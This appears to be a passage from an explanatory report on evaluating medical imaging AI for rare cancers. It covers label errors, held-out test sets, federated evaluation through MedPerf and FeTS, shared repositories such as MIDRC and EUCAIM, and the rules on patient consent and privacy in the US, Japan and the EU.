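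To see what wrong names do to a score, take a model that names the tumour type. It recognises 90% of true thymic carcinomas and wrongly gives that name to 10% of other tumours. If a share *e* of the cases labelled "thymic carcinoma" are really something else, then

measured sensitivity = (1 − *e*) × 0.90 + *e* × 0.10

| Share of wrong labels | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% |
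| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 74% |

The model is equally good in every row. Collecting more cases with the same share of wrong labels wouldn't correct the score, because even a perfect model would score 90% if a tenth of the labels were wrong.

Miscoding distorts test results for rare cancers more because common ones so greatly outnumber them. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 common tumours and 20 of a rare type. If the hospital miscodes just 0.2% of the common tumours as the rare type, an error rate nobody would notice in the archive as a whole, half of the 40 cases labelled as rare will be wrong. Even a model that classified every tumour correctly would then have a measured sensitivity of only 50% for the rare type.

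Wrong labels can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. Suppose ten of 100 thymic carcinomas look unusual and the hospital has filed them under another name. The model recognises 86 of the 90 typical cases and four of the ten unusual ones, so its true sensitivity is 90%. A tester who searches for "thymic carcinoma" finds only the typical cases and measures a sensitivity of about 96%.

A specialist can correct the labels by reviewing the slides, which is practical because a rare cancer has few cases. But reviewing only the cases labelled as the rare cancer would miss the ten misfiled ones, so the specialist also needs to review tumours filed under the names most often confused with that cancer.

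How much a wrong tumour name matters depends on what the model does. The Japanese model only marks tumours and doesn't name them, so a wrong name can't affect its overall detection rate. It can affect only the separate rates for each tumour type, which were close, at 93% for thymic carcinomas and 97% for thymomas. If a tenth of the tumours labelled as carcinomas were really thymomas, the rate for true carcinomas would be 92.6%.

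### Checking the scans and locking the set

Quality checks can make a test too easy by removing poor images, which hospitals using the model will also have. The Japanese researchers excluded 17% of their patients, some of them because of poor images. If the test set lost the same share, about 34 scans are missing from it. A model that found 95% of the tumours on the remaining scans and 70% of those on the missing ones would have an overall sensitivity of 91%. It's better to keep poor scans that a radiologist would have accepted for diagnosis, label them as poor, and report a separate score for them.

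Duplicate patients are a particular risk with rare cancers because a patient may be scanned at both a local hospital and a specialist centre, under a different anonymous number at each. If one scan is used for training and the other for testing, the test is no longer independent. The Japanese researchers avoided this by working from a single list with one scan per patient. Testers who combine lists from several hospitals need to match patients before identifying details are removed.

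Testers lock the set by fixing the list of scans and the right answers before running the model, and by keeping both away from its developers. Takemura and colleagues chose the best version of their model on the 62 tuning scans and only then ran it on the 164 test scans. They published the finished model, so any hospital can try it on its own patients. The scans are not public for privacy reasons, but other researchers can request them. A developer with a rival model would need permission to use them to compare the two models on the same cases.

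A locked test set isn't necessarily external. RSNA organisers deliberately make their private test sets similar to the training data to keep the contest fair. Kitamura and colleagues acknowledge that the winning models have therefore not been shown to perform well on data from other hospitals.

### What the Japanese results support

The model's average Dice score is 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.79–0.84). Its detection rate is 95% (92–98%) at the looser IoU threshold and 87% (81–92%) at the stricter one. These results are good for a rare disease, and they come from an unusually wide range of hospitals.

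But they describe an average, and at least 78 of the 121 hospitals supplied only one scan. The test scans had 5 mm slices because that was the usual thickness at the referring hospitals, not because the researchers required it. The training scans also had slices of 5 mm or more, so the model has been neither trained nor tested on thinner ones.

Fujifilm and Philips machines supplied only six test scans each, so the results for these makes are uncertain. At the looser threshold, the published sensitivity for both is 100%, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. That interval probably comes from resampling, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the same cases. If the model found the tumours in all six scans, every new sample also gives 100%, so the interval has no width. An exact interval for six out of six runs from 54% to 100%.

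The Dice scores by scanner make, which average about 0.86, also don't match the overall score of 0.82. The scores by tumour size and by tumour type both average 0.82, so the error is probably in the scanner results, and Canon's are the most suspect. Canon's Dice score is 0.89, with a published interval of 0.86 to 0.93, which is about as wide as five or six scans would give. Eighty scans with the same spread would give an interval of 0.88 to 0.90.

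The detection results also suggest that Canon's reported scores are too high. An average IoU of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.07 would leave almost no scans below 0.5, yet the model failed to reach 0.5 on 16% of the tumours in Canon scans. If the other four makes' scores are right, Canon's true Dice score is about 0.82. Without this correction, a reader might conclude that the model works best on the make of scanner that the Tokyo centre uses.

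The evidence on tumour size is firmer. Takemura and colleagues found that tumours were significantly smaller in the 17 scans with the lowest Dice scores than in the 17 with the highest. The model's errors included marking part of the aorta or fluid around the heart as tumour, and missing some or all of a small or faint tumour. The researchers advise radiologists to check small and low-contrast tumours by hand. Their comparison doesn't confirm that low contrast is a problem, since the tumours' average brightness hardly differed between the groups. However, it measured only the tumours' brightness, and a tumour is hard to see when it looks similar to the tissue around it.

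### Pooling scans from a few large hospitals

A consortium of large hospitals offers more cases per site. Takemura and colleagues describe CAIMEN, a Chinese system that Tang and colleagues trained on 7,825 cases of mediastinal tumour from 24 centres and tested on 1,216 scans from five institutions, an average of 243 scans each. If each institution supplied about that many and the model found 90% of the tumours, the margin of error at each one would be about four percentage points. Testers could then see whether the model did badly at a particular hospital, which they can't do with the Japanese test. But testing at five institutions gives much less information than testing at 121 about how performance varies across a country.

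The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the Chinese system covers tumours throughout the mediastinum, while the Japanese model covers only those at the front. The Chinese researchers also trained their system by federated learning, in which the scans stay at each hospital. Takemura and colleagues consider that method too complicated for most biomedical researchers.

Testers can also take every case from a fixed period instead of searching for particular tumours. For *Relay learning*, Bo, Guo and colleagues (2023) collected all CT images containing mediastinal tumours over a period at each of eight hospitals, and kept three of the hospitals for external testing. The resulting mix of tumours is closer to what those hospitals see in practice. Their model's external Dice score was 0.62, far below the Japanese score of 0.82.

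Easier cases from referral centres could explain the gap, but so could differences in the model, the outlines and the part of the chest. Bo and colleagues' new training method doesn't seem to be the cause, since a model trained on the pooled scans in the ordinary way scored about the same. A fairer comparison would run the published Japanese model on the front-of-chest tumours in a collection like Bo and colleagues'.

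### MIDRC in the United States

A standing repository gathers scans continuously, so testers don't have to recruit hospitals for every new question. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) began in 2020 in response to COVID-19. Its most useful feature for testers is that it withholds some of its scans. Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* that about 80% of incoming patients go into an open collection and 20% into a closed one. All of a patient's scans go into the same collection, even if they arrive years apart. For each test, MIDRC draws a sample from the closed collection to suit the model's task. The RSNA, which helps to run MIDRC, says the closed collection is also meant to help with regulatory clearance.

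Withholding scans prevents developers from training on them, which they can do with scans in public archives. The US National Cancer Institute supports two large public archives of cancer scans, The Cancer Imaging Archive and the newer Imaging Data Commons, which *National Cancer Institute Imaging Data Commons* describes. Both are good places to look for a rare tumour, but a tester often can't find out whether a developer has already trained on the scans in them.

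MIDRC's split works less well for rare diseases. The software sorts patients by hospital, type of imaging, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, then divides each group 80:20 between the open and closed portions. It doesn't sort by cancer type. When a group is too small to divide in that ratio, the software assigns patients at random, and Baughan and colleagues found that for very rare categories their method did no better than a simple random split. If a hospital sends in five thymic carcinomas, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of them ends up in the closed portion. To hold back 71, the number in the Japanese test set, MIDRC would need about 355, nearly twice as many as the Tokyo centre found in 24 years. It could instead withhold a larger share of rare cancers.

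Developers whose models are tested on the closed portion receive only summary results, not scores for individual cases. This keeps them from learning the answers, but it also prevents the kind of error audit that revealed the chest drain problem, in which a radiologist reviews the missed cases. Someone inside MIDRC would have to do that audit for a rare cancer, where a handful of misses may be the most informative part of the test.

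MIDRC's size figures are of little use for judging how much cancer imaging it holds. Baughan and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of 54,185 patients. In a random sample of 5,000 patients from the open collection, 910 had a CT scan and 27 an MRI, and most of the rest had only X-rays. A slide presentation by MIDRC (2024) gives a total of more than 732,000, but this counts imaging series rather than patients and includes the National Cancer Institute's Imaging Data Commons.

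MIDRC is shifting its focus to oncology and other diseases, according to OHIF's *The Medical Imaging Data Resource Center (MIDRC)* and a copy of MIDRC's home page dated June 2026. According to the home page, registered users who accept a data use agreement can access the open collection.

*Japan-Medical Image Database (J-MID)* describes a national repository whose central server collects CT and MRI scans, along with the radiologists' reports, from ten major university hospitals. Testers could search those reports for a rare tumour but would still need pathology to confirm the diagnosis.

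### EUCAIM in Europe

The European Federation for Cancer Images (EUCAIM) is a project with €18 million of EU funding. Its platform, Cancer Image Europe, links image collections that stay with the institutions that hold them. In September 2025 it connected 83 datasets covering nine types of cancer and about 107,000 patients, according to Pplware's *Portugal está numa das maiores redes europeias de IA contra o cancro*. In 2026, Información's *Alicante se conecta al gran banco europeo de imágenes contra el cáncer* reported that the network had just opened its data to researchers and radiologists.

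The European Commission's *European Cancer Imaging Initiative* promises both common and rare cancers, but nine cancer types is a small number next to the 198 rare cancers on Gatta and colleagues' European list. EUCAIM's *User Guide for Researchers* describes a search tool that filters by diagnosis, type of imaging, body part and scanner manufacturer, and returns the number of matching patients in each collection. Before applying, a tester could use it to find out in minutes whether the platform has 50 cases of a rare cancer or none, and whether they all come from one make of scanner.

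Getting access to scans takes longer than finding them. The European Society of Radiology's *Cancer Image Europe* sets out EUCAIM's access rules. Applicants, including those from companies, must prove their identity, state their project's purpose and duration, and supply an ethics committee's certificate and, where relevant, an analysis of the AI's risks. The work must aim to produce new scientific knowledge, and EUCAIM expects users to publish their findings, so a company that wanted only a private check of its product might not qualify. If EUCAIM enforces publication, bad results should also be harder to hide.

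The minimum information for each patient includes the tumour's site and microscopic type, and the number of days between the scan and the diagnosis. This interval is especially useful because testers can use it to pick scans made before the diagnosis and leave out those made after treatment had changed the tumour's appearance.

That minimum doesn't include an outline of the tumour, and ESR says EUCAIM relies on the institutions to ensure the quality of their data. For a rare cancer, testers may therefore have to arrange their own outlines and a specialist's review of the slides. Users can't download scans to their own devices, so the people drawing the outlines would have to work inside the platform or at the hospital that holds the scans.

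## Can hospitals run the model themselves and keep their scans?

Hospitals can test a model without sending their scans anywhere. In federated evaluation, the organisers send the model to each hospital, which runs it on its own computers and returns only the scores. This lets the organisers include hospitals that can't or won't release patient images, but they usually can't look at the scans and labels behind a score.

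In federated learning, by contrast, hospitals train a model together by repeatedly sending back updates to its internal numbers. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, consider evaluation much less risky for patients because scores contain far less information than training updates. During evaluation, the model also needs no network connection while it runs, so a hospital can more easily see exactly what it will send out.

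### A test with MedPerf, step by step

MedPerf is an open platform for federated evaluation, built by a group of companies, universities and hospitals. A test runs roughly as follows:

1. The organisers define the task, the scan format, the labelling rules and the measures, and supply software that prepares the scans and calculates the scores.
2. Each developer packages a trained model in a container, a file that bundles the model with the software it needs, and registers it with the MedPerf server.
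3. Each hospital finds its cases, converts the scans to the agreed format, labels them and registers the dataset. The scans stay where they are.
4. The hospital runs the model on its own machines, and the scoring software compares the model's output with the hospital's labels.
5. Someone at the hospital checks the scores, approves them and returns them to the server.

It helps if hospitals report counts as well as percentages. Suppose a model found 3 of 4 thymic carcinomas at one hospital, 5 of 5 at another and 1 of 2 at a third. The total is 9 of 11, or 82%, but the average of the three percentages is 75%, because it gives the hospital with two cases as much weight as the one with five.

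Early users of MedPerf complained about thin documentation, which its developers have since rewritten, and about error messages that made faults hard to trace. Organisers also had so little information about each dataset that they had to check by hand whether it suited the test. MedPerf can handle models available only online, such as GPT-4, but the hospital then has to send patient data to an outside service.

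### The FeTS challenge

The most detailed results come from the 2022 round of the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, which used MedPerf. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes how 32 institutions on six continents tested 41 models on MRI scans from 2,625 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Glioblastoma has about three new cases per 100,000 people a year, so it is rare by both the European and American thresholds, though it is about 40 times as common as thymic carcinoma.

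Five of the models were official entries, and the other 36 came from an earlier contest, BraTS 2021, with the same training images. Each model had to outline three nested regions: the enhancing tumour, which lights up after an injection of contrast dye; the tumour core, which adds dead tissue; and the whole tumour, which adds the surrounding swelling. (A separate part of the challenge compared methods of federated learning in a simulation.)

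Zenk and colleagues added 24 institutions that had supplied no training scans to eight from the BraTS test set. Dubey and Huo, who reanalysed the results, count 26 institutions as unseen in training and six as seen. Both counts total 32, and they are consistent if two of the eight BraTS institutions had supplied test scans but no training scans. The reanalysis excluded one of the 26 unseen institutions because one model had failed on all 81 cases there. The remaining 25 had between 9 and 250 cases each, with a median of 83.

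Most models did well at most institutions. The top-ranked one, a combination of ten networks, had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most of them. But scores were lower at several institutions, including numbers 10, 11, 16 and 30, mainly for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. The best models had similar scores at any one institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. So a hospital choosing among the leading models would learn more from testing them on its own scans than from the overall ranking.

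The top model also failed badly on individual patients, both at institutions that had supplied training scans and at ones that had not. When Zenk and colleagues looked at the worst cases, they found several recurring errors:

- The models marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour.
- They missed small enhancing spots that were separate from the main tumour.
- They marked tissue as enhancing tumour although it was already bright before the contrast injection.
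- They marked seemingly random areas as dead tissue when the edge of the dead or fluid-filled part was unclear.

The researchers could inspect only scans that the organisers held centrally. For scans that stayed at the hospitals, they could see the low scores but not what had caused them. They also had little information about the patients and the scanning methods, so they couldn't tell whether a low-scoring hospital had unusual tumours or an unusual scanner. Hospitals could avoid this problem by returning the scanner make, field strength and slice thickness with each score.

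Only one of the five official entries, model 10, was designed to work at unfamiliar hospitals. It adjusts some of its internal settings to each new scan. It ranked ninth of all 41 models, and the top six were all older BraTS models. The challenge therefore doesn't show whether developers can make a model more reliable at new hospitals by using information about where each training scan came from.

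### Labels that the organisers can't check

After the challenge, 16 institutions shared the labels of 1,201 patients, and one of the organisers found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or very rough, some scans were duplicates, and in others the software had misaligned the images or failed to remove the skull properly. In 43 cases, someone had labelled blood as enhancing tumour.

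The results hardly changed when Zenk and colleagues excluded the 125 cases. They suggest this may be because the training labels contain some of the same mistakes. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour scores well against a reference outline with the same error. Nobody checked the remaining 1,500 or so cases this way. If they had the same error rate, about 150 would have major errors.

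The way hospitals drew the outlines may also have favoured the models. The organisers gave the hospitals in the federation three models trained on BraTS data to produce a first outline, which a local expert then corrected. The models under test were also trained on BraTS data. If an expert left a small mistake in the first outline, a model that made the same mistake would score higher than one that was right. The paper compares the models' scores with a Dice score of about 0.83 between human readers, but a higher score doesn't show that a model is better than a second expert who starts from a blank image.

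A hospital can look for labelling errors without sharing any scans. Zenk and colleagues ranked the cases by how well a leading model's outline agreed with the label. The fifth with the lowest agreement contained 54% of the major errors. For 1,201 patients, that means reviewing 240 cases to find 68 errors. But low agreement can mean that the label is right and the model's outline is wrong. If a hospital corrects only the labels with low agreement, it will miss errors that the model also makes, and the model's score will end up too high. It is safer to have a specialist who hasn't seen the model's outline review both the low-agreement cases and a random sample of the others. With ten cases of a rare cancer, the specialist can review them all.

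### Staff time, not computing, was the bottleneck

Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per patient for each model. Setting up the software across the institutions took several weeks. The organisers first tried the setup at a few institutions and noted the common problems. They then had every institution run a reference model on example cases to find technical faults, and on its own scans to find faults in the data.

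Institutions still had many problems running the models. Some IT departments did not allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organisers converted the models to another format. Five institutions could run only some of the models, in several cases because the packaged BraTS models didn't work with the local graphics processors. The official entries ran everywhere because the organisers had recommended a standard base for their containers. Fixing most faults took a slow exchange of log files, emails and video calls.

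This effort is harder to justify for a very rare cancer. If the number of cases fell in proportion to incidence, an institution with 83 glioblastomas would have about two thymic carcinomas. One model could process them in two or three minutes, but the hospital would still have to do much the same setup work. Federated evaluation therefore makes most sense when hospitals have dozens of cases each, or when they can reuse the same installation to test many models and diseases. Zenk and colleagues suggest using it as a second phase, after a smaller test on centrally held scans has identified the promising models. They warn that changes in staff, hardware or software can make an installation hard to maintain.

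### When hospitals return less than a full score

Some hospitals may agree to return only a yes or no, or a rounded figure. Dubey and Huo used the FeTS results to estimate what organisers lose when this happens. For each of 12 comparisons between model 10 and another official entry, they used the published scores to calculate a p-value for every hospital. The p-value is the chance that model 10 would win in at least as many patients as it did if a coin toss decided the winner for each patient. For example, if model 10 had the higher Dice score in 50 of a hospital's 83 patients, the p-value would be about 0.04. Dubey and Huo then simulated hospitals returning less information, while keeping the chance of any false finding across the 12 comparisons at no more than 5%.

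| What each of the 25 hospitals returns | Rule for combining the answers | Comparisons that favour model 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the p-value is at most 0.803 | All 25 must answer yes | 5 of 12 |
| Whether the p-value is below 0.5 | At least 20 must answer yes | 8 of 12 |
| Which of four equal bands it falls in | Combined score | 10 of 12 |
| Which of eight equal bands it falls in | Combined score | 11 of 12 |
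| The exact p-value | Combined score | 12 of 12 |

The first rule detects the least because a poor result at a single hospital can block a finding. The loss of statistical power comes from rounding the results, not from leaving the scans at the hospitals. In theory, once there are enough bands, doubling their number cuts this loss to about a quarter. Organisers who can't get exact results should therefore ask for eight bands rather than a yes or no.

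Even the bottom row of the table doesn't show that model 10 is better overall, because an advantage at a single hospital is enough for a finding. Against model 8, there is good evidence of an advantage at 20 or more of the 25 hospitals in every tumour region. Against model 11, the evidence for the tumour core and the whole tumour is only strong enough to establish an advantage at one hospital. Two of the four rivals, models 11 and 54, ranked above model 10 in the challenge, which also measured how far apart the outlines' edges were.

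These rules would work badly for hospitals with a single case. If model 10 wins on that patient, the p-value is 0.5, and if it loses, the p-value is 1. The hospital could never answer yes under the second rule, and under the first rule one loss would block the whole finding. For a very rare cancer, hospitals should return the raw counts so that the organisers can add them up.

### Scores from one or two patients

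A count that covers only one patient reveals that patient's result. If a hospital reports that the model missed its only thymic carcinoma, in a woman in her thirties scanned in March, someone who knows her might recognise her and learn her diagnosis. Averages can also reveal individual results. Suppose a hospital reports an average Dice score of 0.80 for ten patients, then 0.75 a month later after adding an eleventh. The new patient's score must be 11 × 0.75 − 10 × 0.80, or 0.25.

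Statistical offices often deal with this by withholding small counts, but a rare-cancer test may consist mostly of them. At least 78 of the 121 hospitals in the Japanese external test supplied only one scan. A rule against reporting fewer than five cases from a hospital would have removed at least 78 of the 164 scans, or nearly half. Returning bands instead of exact figures makes a result less precise but doesn't guarantee privacy, and Dubey and Huo do not claim that it does.

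A trusted intermediary could also add up the hospitals' counts and pass on only the total. The organisers would get the overall sensitivity for the rare cancer, but could not see whether the model failed at a particular hospital or on a particular scanner. The intermediary could release separate totals for each scanner make if each total covered enough patients. The FeTS organisers went further and published a score for every patient, with numbers in place of the institutions' names, which made the reanalysis possible. Publishing individual scores is easier to defend for an institution with 83 patients than for one with two.

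### What FeTS++ will test

*The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the next round, due in 2027, but reports no results yet. The round will use scans from more than 3,500 patients and add meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. Entrants will compete on methods of federated learning with a fixed model, and the organisers will run the entries on hidden scans in a simulator. The results will therefore provide little evidence about the practical difficulties of running finished models at dozens of hospitals.

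Its second task, telling glioma (the group of tumours that includes glioblastoma) from meningioma, is a real example of confounding by site. Of the 26 training institutions, 16 supplied only gliomas and two only meningiomas. Tang and colleagues don't say whether the hidden test set includes both tumour types from the same institutions. The diagnoses also vary in quality, because the gliomas from sub-Saharan Africa and some of the meningiomas were diagnosed from imaging. Pathology confirmed the other gliomas.

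### Bringing scans and models together in one place

Organisers can also collect the scans on a secure central platform and have developers send their models there. Developers never get the scans, but the platform's staff can open them, check the labels and investigate the cases the models missed.

*ClinValAI* (Ramwala, Lowry and colleagues, 2024) describes open-source software for building such a platform in a hospital's own cloud storage. The developer uploads a packaged model, which runs behind the hospital's firewall, and can control access to it with a licence file. The researchers used the software to run Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer risk, on 26,449 mammography exams from 14,291 patients at four facilities of the University of Washington's health system. A state cancer registry showed that 543 of the exams were followed by breast cancer within five years. The test shows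 that the approach works on a large scale, though for a common cancer and within one health system.

ClinValAI includes checks that would also be useful in a federated test. Before the model runs, the software looks for damaged files, unsupported scanners and missing details, such as which breast an image shows, and fills in some of those details from other records. Afterwards, it looks for exams without a result. Suppose a model crashes on three of 20 rare tumours and finds the other 17. If testers drop the crashes, its sensitivity appears to be 100%, but a hospital using it would get a correct result for only 85% of these patients. Testers should report how many scans they excluded and why, including scans from unsupported scanners, because a hospital that owns such a scanner can't use the model.

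VAI-B, a Swedish platform for testing breast-imaging AI, combines mammograms from several hospitals. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm stores the data, and companies' models process the images in a private cloud. A platform like this is installed only once and runs every model on the same hardware, so it avoids most of the technical problems that FeTS had. But each hospital has to be willing and legally able to release its scans.

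For a rare cancer, combining the two approaches may work best. Hospitals with only a few cases could send their scans to a central platform, which spares them the setup work and pools their patients with others before anyone reports a score. A specialist centre with 50 or 100 cases could keep its scans and run the same packaged model locally. The organisers could check the central labels themselves and ask the specialist centre to have an outside pathologist and radiologist review a sample of its cases on site.

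## Do patients have to consent?

Patients usually don't have to consent if the scans already exist and the testers only use them to test a model. American, Japanese and many European rules let hospitals use old scans without asking each patient, as long as they protect patients' identities. But the conditions vary by country, and a rare diagnosis makes it harder to hide whose scan it is.

Hospitals can handle permission in four ways. With *specific consent*, a patient agrees to one named study. With *broad consent*, a patient agrees once to a range of future research. Under an *opt-out*, the hospital may use the scan unless the patient objects. Under a *waiver*, an ethics board decides that the researchers don't have to ask. Hospitals can also combine these, as the National Cancer Center Hospital in Tokyo did for its mediastinal tumour study.

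### A waiver and an opt-out in Japan

Takemura and colleagues did not need consent because they used existing, de-identified data and the study posed no more than minimal risk. They published information about the study and gave patients a chance to decline, but they don't report how many did. Refusal isn't among the reasons they give for excluding 147 patients, so probably few declined, unless the researchers left those who declined out of the initial count.

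An opt-out protects only the patients who hear about it. The study's approval number dates from 2023, so a patient diagnosed in 2000 would have had to see the announcement more than two decades later to opt out. Many patients had presumably died by then.

### Waivers in the United States

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, applies mostly to federally funded studies. It covers only living people, and it exempts some research on existing records, for example when researchers record the information in a form that doesn't readily reveal who the patients are. For studies that aren't exempt, an institutional review board (IRB), the American term for an ethics board, can waive consent. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services, gives five conditions, which are in section 46.116(f) of the federal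 regulations:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it.
- The waiver will not harm the patients' rights and welfare.
- Where appropriate, patients receive relevant information afterwards.

A test on existing scans easily meets the minimal-risk condition if the hospital guards the data well, because no patient gets an extra scan or different treatment. Testers may need names at first to match a scan to its pathology report or to find patients who attended two hospitals. They can then replace the names with codes.

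The practicability condition is the hardest to interpret. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) advises researchers that the question is whether they could practicably do the research, not whether they could practicably get consent. Emory IRB's *Waiver of Consent* quotes a 2008 letter from a federal advisory committee that gives "feasible" as one accepted meaning of "practicable".

The number of patients with a rare cancer is rarely an obstacle to asking for their consent, since a hospital with ten cases can write ten letters. Testers who want a waiver therefore need to show that many patients have died or moved away, and that leaving them out would make the test results misleading. This argument is weaker for scans collected after the application, because staff could ask those patients in person, so CHOP wants a thorough justification for a waiver that covers them.

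Boards don't always agree on how to apply the conditions. The same committee, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), wrote that boards struggled to interpret them. According to a document on an older version of the Common Rule, available from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, the variation is especially evident in research at several sites. The current rule should reduce this problem because it generally requires US institutions in a joint study to rely on a single board. Hospitals abroad still need their own approvals.

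Developers who want to use a test in an FDA application may also have to follow the agency's consent rules. A 2023 final rule, *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent*, allows an exception from consent for clinical investigations that pose no more than minimal risk and include appropriate safeguards.

If a patient refuses a hospital's request for broad consent, no board can later waive consent for research on that patient's identifiable scans. A hospital that asks everyone must therefore keep a list of refusals, and testers must check their cases against it. The rule respects a clear refusal, but it also gives hospitals a reason not to ask, because a hospital that never asked can still seek a waiver for all its patients.

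### What HIPAA lets hospitals share

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) controls how US hospitals disclose patient records, whether or not the Common Rule applies. Under HIPAA, hospitals have three main ways to share scans for research without each patient's authorisation.

| Route | What the hospital must do | Details that can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Remove 18 kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone | State, year, sex, diagnosis and age up to 89 |
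| Expert determination | Have a qualified expert document that the risk of identification is very small | Whatever the expert accepts |
| Limited data set | Remove names and other direct identifiers, and sign a data use agreement with the recipient | Also full dates, town and postcode |

An IRB or a privacy board can also waive the authorisation. Safe Harbor is the simplest of the three routes, but it requires hospitals to remove the day and month of the scan. Testers who want to compare scans from before and after a software upgrade may need a limited data set or an expert determination instead. None of the routes requires a hospital to remove the scanner make or slice thickness, although Safe Harbor and limited data sets exclude the machine's serial number.

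Safe Harbor works less well for a very rare cancer. At the incidence given earlier, a state with 600,000 people would have about one case of thymic carcinoma every two years. A file labelled "thymic carcinoma, 2024" with the name of that state may describe only one person, even though it contains none of the listed identifiers. A hospital that knows the remaining details could identify the patient can't rely on Safe Harbor.

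### Consent under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows scientific research on health records without patients' consent if it is based on EU or national law and has safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. But countries may add their own conditions for health data, so a collection that is lawful without consent in one country may need it in another. In Finland, for example, a public agency can permit research on health records without consent, while Ireland made explicit consent the default for health research in 2018, with exceptions.

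The European Union adopted Regulation 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space (EHDS) in February 2025. It will add a common EU route for "secondary use" of health data, meaning use for purposes such as research rather than the patient's own care. The main provisions on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. The permitted purposes explicitly include testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems and medical devices, as part of research that benefits public health or the quality and safety of care.

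Testers will apply to a national health data access body and explain which scans they need and why. The body has three months to decide on a complete application, or up to six if the case is complex. If it grants a permit, it requests the data from the hospitals and normally has two months after receiving them to give the testers access. The testers then work in a secure processing environment, a computer system from which they can download only non-personal results.

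Testers will get anonymised data unless they can show that they need pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone else holds the key. They can apply for scans from several countries with a single form, but each country's body decides separately.

The regulation's secondary-use rules apply to scans in hospitals' electronic records from 2029, and to data from clinical trials and research cohorts from 26 March 2031. A rare-cancer collection that researchers have already assembled may therefore become available later than the hospital scans it came from. The regulation also has a 2031 date for medical images, but that date concerns their exchange for patient care.

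Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and they can change their minds. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026), which is not legally binding, explains some limits of this right. An opt-out doesn't cover anonymised data or records in another country, and it doesn't stop a cancer registry from using data under a separate national law.

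A country may allow some organisations to access the data of patients who have opted out. The organisation must be a public body, or be carrying out or commissioned to do public work, and it must have no other way to get the data in time. A company that only wants to test its own product would not qualify.

The EU is still preparing the practical rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirement in Commission Implementing Regulation on minimum metadata elements* (2026) reports that a consultation on how hospitals should describe their datasets closed on 12 May. According to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), the Commission published draft rules for cross-border access on 1 September and took comments until 29 September.

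ICT&health's *EHDS gaat van Europese regels naar uitvoering in de praktijk* describes a workshop where about 130 representatives of EU countries, European projects and the Commission identified further problems. AI developers often can't predict how much data or computing power they will need, and it isn't settled when models and results may leave a secure environment. Testing a finished model should be easier to plan than training one, since the testers already know which model they will run and roughly how long it takes per scan.

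### Why rarity makes patients easier to identify

Suppose a region has five cases of a cancer a year, and a test set records each patient's sex and one of six age bands. That makes 12 possible groups. If all the groups are equally likely, the chance that none of the other four patients shares a given patient's group is (11/12)⁴, or 71%. Anyone who knows that a neighbour in her forties had this cancer that year could probably pick out her scan.

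Grouping several years together helps a great deal:

| Period recorded | Cases | Average per group | Chance that a patient is alone in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 0.4 | 71% |
| Five years | 25 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Ten years | 50 | 4.2 | 1% |

Most cancers are more common in older people, so real patients are not spread so evenly, and a young patient stands out more than the table suggests.

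Details that are useful for testing can undo this protection. If the ten-year file also records which of five makes of scanner was used for each patient, there are 60 groups, and a patient's chance of being alone in a group rises from 1% to 44%. An outsider rarely knows which scanner was used for a neighbour, but if only one hospital in the region owns that make, the make reveals the hospital. Testers can keep the detailed file in a secure environment and publish only the totals for each make.

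To identify a patient who is the only one in a group, someone still has to connect the scan to a name, perhaps through a newspaper story, a fundraising page or a post in a patient group. These sources are more of a problem for rare cancers, because patients may publicise their illness to find others with the same diagnosis.

### Faces in head scans

A head scan can identify a patient even with no accompanying information, because software can reconstruct the patient's face from it. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019) reconstructed the faces of 84 volunteers from MRI scans and compared them with photographs. Face-recognition software ranked the correct photograph first for 70 volunteers (83%) and in the top five for 80 (95%).

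The software had to choose among only 84 people, which is much easier than searching a whole country. But when a cancer is rare, someone who knows the diagnosis, the region and the approximate year may also have only a few dozen candidates to consider.

The usual protection is defacing, in which software removes, blurs or replaces the face in the scan. In *Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (2021), Schwarz and colleagues tested several programs on scans of 157 volunteers. Face recognition matched 97% of the scans before defacing and 28–38% after defacing with popular programs. Defacing also slightly changed automated brain measurements.

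Defacing can ruin the test for some cancers, because a program that removes the front of the head may cut away part of a tumour in the nose or eye socket. Even when the tumour is deep in the brain, a model trained on complete heads may behave differently on defaced ones. A hospital can check this by running the model on both versions of the same scans. If the scores differ, it's better to keep the original images at the hospital or in a secure environment and run the model there.

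Chest images usually don't show the face, but software can still match two images of the same person. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*, trained a network to do this and reached an AUC of 0.994. To identify a patient in a test set, someone would need another X-ray with the patient's name on it. Testers could use the same technique to find patients who appear twice under different codes.

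### Who is missing when everyone must consent

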